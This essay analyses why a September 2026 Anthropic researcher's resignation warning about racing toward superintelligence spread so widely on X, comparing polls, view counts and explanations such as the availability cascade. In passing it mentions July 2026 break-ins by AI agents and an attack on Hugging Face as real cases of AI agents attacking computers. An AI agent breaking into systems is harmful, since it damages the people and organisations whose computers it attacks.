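Many people wanted AI to move more slowly well before September. In January, 59% of voters told Fox News that AI was moving too quickly, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In May, the figure was 71% in an Economist/YouGov poll reported in Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). The 12-point difference may come from the change of pollster, but events later in the year cannot explain either majority.

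### Three resignation posts

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in early September 2026 and wrote on X that the company and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives" by racing toward superintelligence. Other researchers had already left AI companies with public warnings, but those had much less effect. Lichtenberg (2026) collected the view counts for Fortune in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. Fortune's journalists used generative AI to research the article, and an editor checked it.

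| | Jan Leike, OpenAI | Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic | Jacob Coxon, Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | May 2024 | February 2026 | September 2026 |
| Words quoted from the post | safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | "the world is in peril" | "gambling with our lives" |
| Views | 6.1 million | about 1 million in 48 hours | over 100 million within days |
| Opposition to data centres | barely existed as an issue | just becoming a majority | 71% or more against one nearby |
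| Break-ins by AI agents in the news | no | no | yes |

Leike and Coxon both wrote that a leading company was putting its race ahead of safety, and Lichtenberg calls their posts "nearly identical". But Coxon told readers that their own lives were at stake, while Leike's line could have come from an employee of any careless manufacturer. Coxon's post may have spread further simply because it was blunter.

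X can also count the same user more than once, so if each user saw Coxon's post five times on average, 100 million views would mean 20 million people. Some of them scrolled past, and others shared it to make fun of it. Lichtenberg confuses views with accounts when he writes that "over 100 million accounts on X" are telling us the public is ready to discuss an AI apocalypse. The view count measures how often the post was displayed, not how many readers agreed with it.

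### Why Coxon's post spread

Lichtenberg's main explanation is that the audience was already hostile to data centres. Three trackers found that opinion on data centres shifted from an even three-way split to majority opposition in February and March 2026. In the first quarter, local opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion. By September, 77% of Americans were worried about electricity prices. People who already resented AI companies could have been more willing to share a post accusing those companies of recklessness.

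However, public opinion has also moved without that resentment of data centres. The largest rise in Pew's series came in the first half of 2023, when data centres were not a political issue. Sharma also had a more hostile audience than Leike did, but got about a sixth as many views. The Reuters/Ipsos figure did not rise in 2026, although it should have if opposition to data centres had made people fear extinction. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* treats hostility to data centres and fear of extinction as "distinct channels of opposition", which fits the polls better. That hostility may explain part of the post's reach, but it hasn't visibly changed what people believe about extinction.

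Fear of job losses is a similarly limited explanation. In Gallup's polls, the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce jobs rose from 73% in 2025 to 79% in 2026. That rise seems too gradual to explain why one post got about a hundred times as many views as another from seven months earlier. CBS News found that people who expect AI to take jobs are also more pessimistic about its other effects, so workers who fear being replaced may be quicker to believe that AI companies are dangerous. It is equally possible that people who already distrust AI expect the worst about jobs.

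The break-ins of July 2026 fit the order of events better, since they came after Sharma's post and before Coxon's. They also gave readers a real case of AI agents attacking somebody's computers. That month, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the government to support "deliberately pacing" development. Political analysts at The Argument, an online magazine, expected that opinion could move quickly once a theoretical danger became real, and one of them feared that it would take a crisis. The attack on Hugging Face made the danger more concrete, but voters were no more likely to see a risk to humankind in October than a year earlier. The attack may have made people pay attention to a possibility that most of them already accepted.

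Coxon's colleagues also helped his post spread. Evan Hubinger backed him publicly, and Joe Benton, another safety researcher at Anthropic, called his account "broadly accurate", which made it hard to dismiss Coxon as one disgruntled employee. But they were responding to the post, so their support can explain only why it kept spreading. Hourly view counts would show how much of the growth came after Hubinger's reply.

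Years of books, films and podcasts may have made the argument familiar enough for people to understand a short post. But if familiarity alone determined the size of an audience, Sharma would have had a larger one than Leike, because Sharma wrote almost two years later. It is more plausible that earlier media prepared the journalists and politicians who took up Coxon's warning. Senators from both parties responded to it within days.

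Chance could account for a surprising amount of a message's reach. Sharma's post got about 200 views for every repost. Suppose each repost of some message puts it in front of 200 new people, and 0.45% of them repost it. Each repost then leads to 0.9 more, and the message reaches ten times its original audience. If the repost rate is a tenth higher, at 0.495%, each repost leads to 0.99 more and the message reaches a hundred times its original audience. An influential account that happens to be online, or a small change in X's algorithm, could make that much difference.

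For this reason, a fairly small cause could have produced the large gap between Coxon and Sharma. Any one of these half-dozen explanations might have been enough to make the post spread widely, and three posts are too few to tell them apart.

### Availability cascades

The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described how a belief can spread through a self-reinforcing process they called an availability cascade. People judge a danger partly by how easily it comes to mind. When a warning gets attention, more people find the danger plausible and mention it to others, which makes it come to mind even more easily. Journalists notice the interest and write more stories.

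That process works the same way whether or not the warning is true, because repetition makes any danger easier to recall, real or imaginary. So neither calling the reaction to Coxon a cascade nor pointing to his 100 million views helps establish whether he is right. If one in a thousand true warnings goes viral, and the same share of false ones, then learning that a warning went viral should not change your opinion of it. If experts' scrutiny made true warnings twice as likely as false ones to spread, learning that a warning went viral should double the odds you give it of being true, but somebody would have to show that scrutiny has this effect on X.

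In a related process called an information cascade, people copy the conclusions they see others reach because the crowd seems to know more than they do. Each new supporter then adds to the apparent agreement without adding evidence. Hubinger works on alignment and had formed his own view, so his support is stronger evidence than a stranger's repost. But it isn't fully independent confirmation, because he and Coxon worked at the same company and probably heard many of the same arguments.

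Coxon's post clearly led to widespread attention. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 69% of Americans said they had followed the news about AI companies calling for a slowdown. There is less evidence that people changed their beliefs. The share who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest since Reuters/Ipsos began asking in March. If the August sample was as large as September's 1,277, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. Quinnipiac found that views of AI's harm in daily life had barely changed since March.

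YouGov's polls suggest a faster change. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that in a survey from 18 to 21 September, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. YouGov published *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* after the same week of warnings. So worry about AI may well have risen in September even if belief in the possibility of extinction didn't, though nobody can yet tell whether the rise will last.

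### What timing can show

Famous people's warnings about AI seem to have had little effect on British public opinion until people could try the technology themselves. Some of the best evidence comes from a long-running YouGov (2023) series that asks Britons to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction. In 2016, 5% chose robots or AI, although Musk, Gates and Hawking had been warning about AI for about two years. The share rose suddenly only after ChatGPT's release, and in 2023 it was 10 points higher than in February 2022.

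Even this doesn't show that the technology itself changed opinion in 2023. Pew's surveys before and after the jump in American concern were more than seven months apart. Those months included the release of GPT-4, but also the letter calling for a pause, Yudkowsky's article in Time, Hinton's departure from Google and the statement on extinction. The surveys can measure only the combined effect of these events.

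More frequent surveys would only partly solve the problem, because advances in AI cause much of the media attention. GPT-4 prompted the letter, and the attack on Hugging Face gave reporters a reason to take Coxon seriously. A person who becomes worried after reading about the attack is responding to both the event and its coverage. Pollsters also make the effect of coverage harder to measure by writing new questions when a subject is in the news. Public First was questioning people for Politico within days of Coxon's post, but answers to a question first asked after the post can't be used to measure what the post changed, because there are no earlier answers to compare them with.

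Timing is more useful for ruling out causes than for establishing them. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* can't have caused a rise in concern that came two years before it was published. Pew finished its latest survey in June 2026, so neither the July break-ins nor Coxon contributed to the record level of concern among young adults.

Researchers could learn more from a survey that happened to be under way when he posted, by comparing people who answered the day before with similar people who answered the day after, when the news had changed but AI itself had not. Even then, they would measure only the effect of one day's news.
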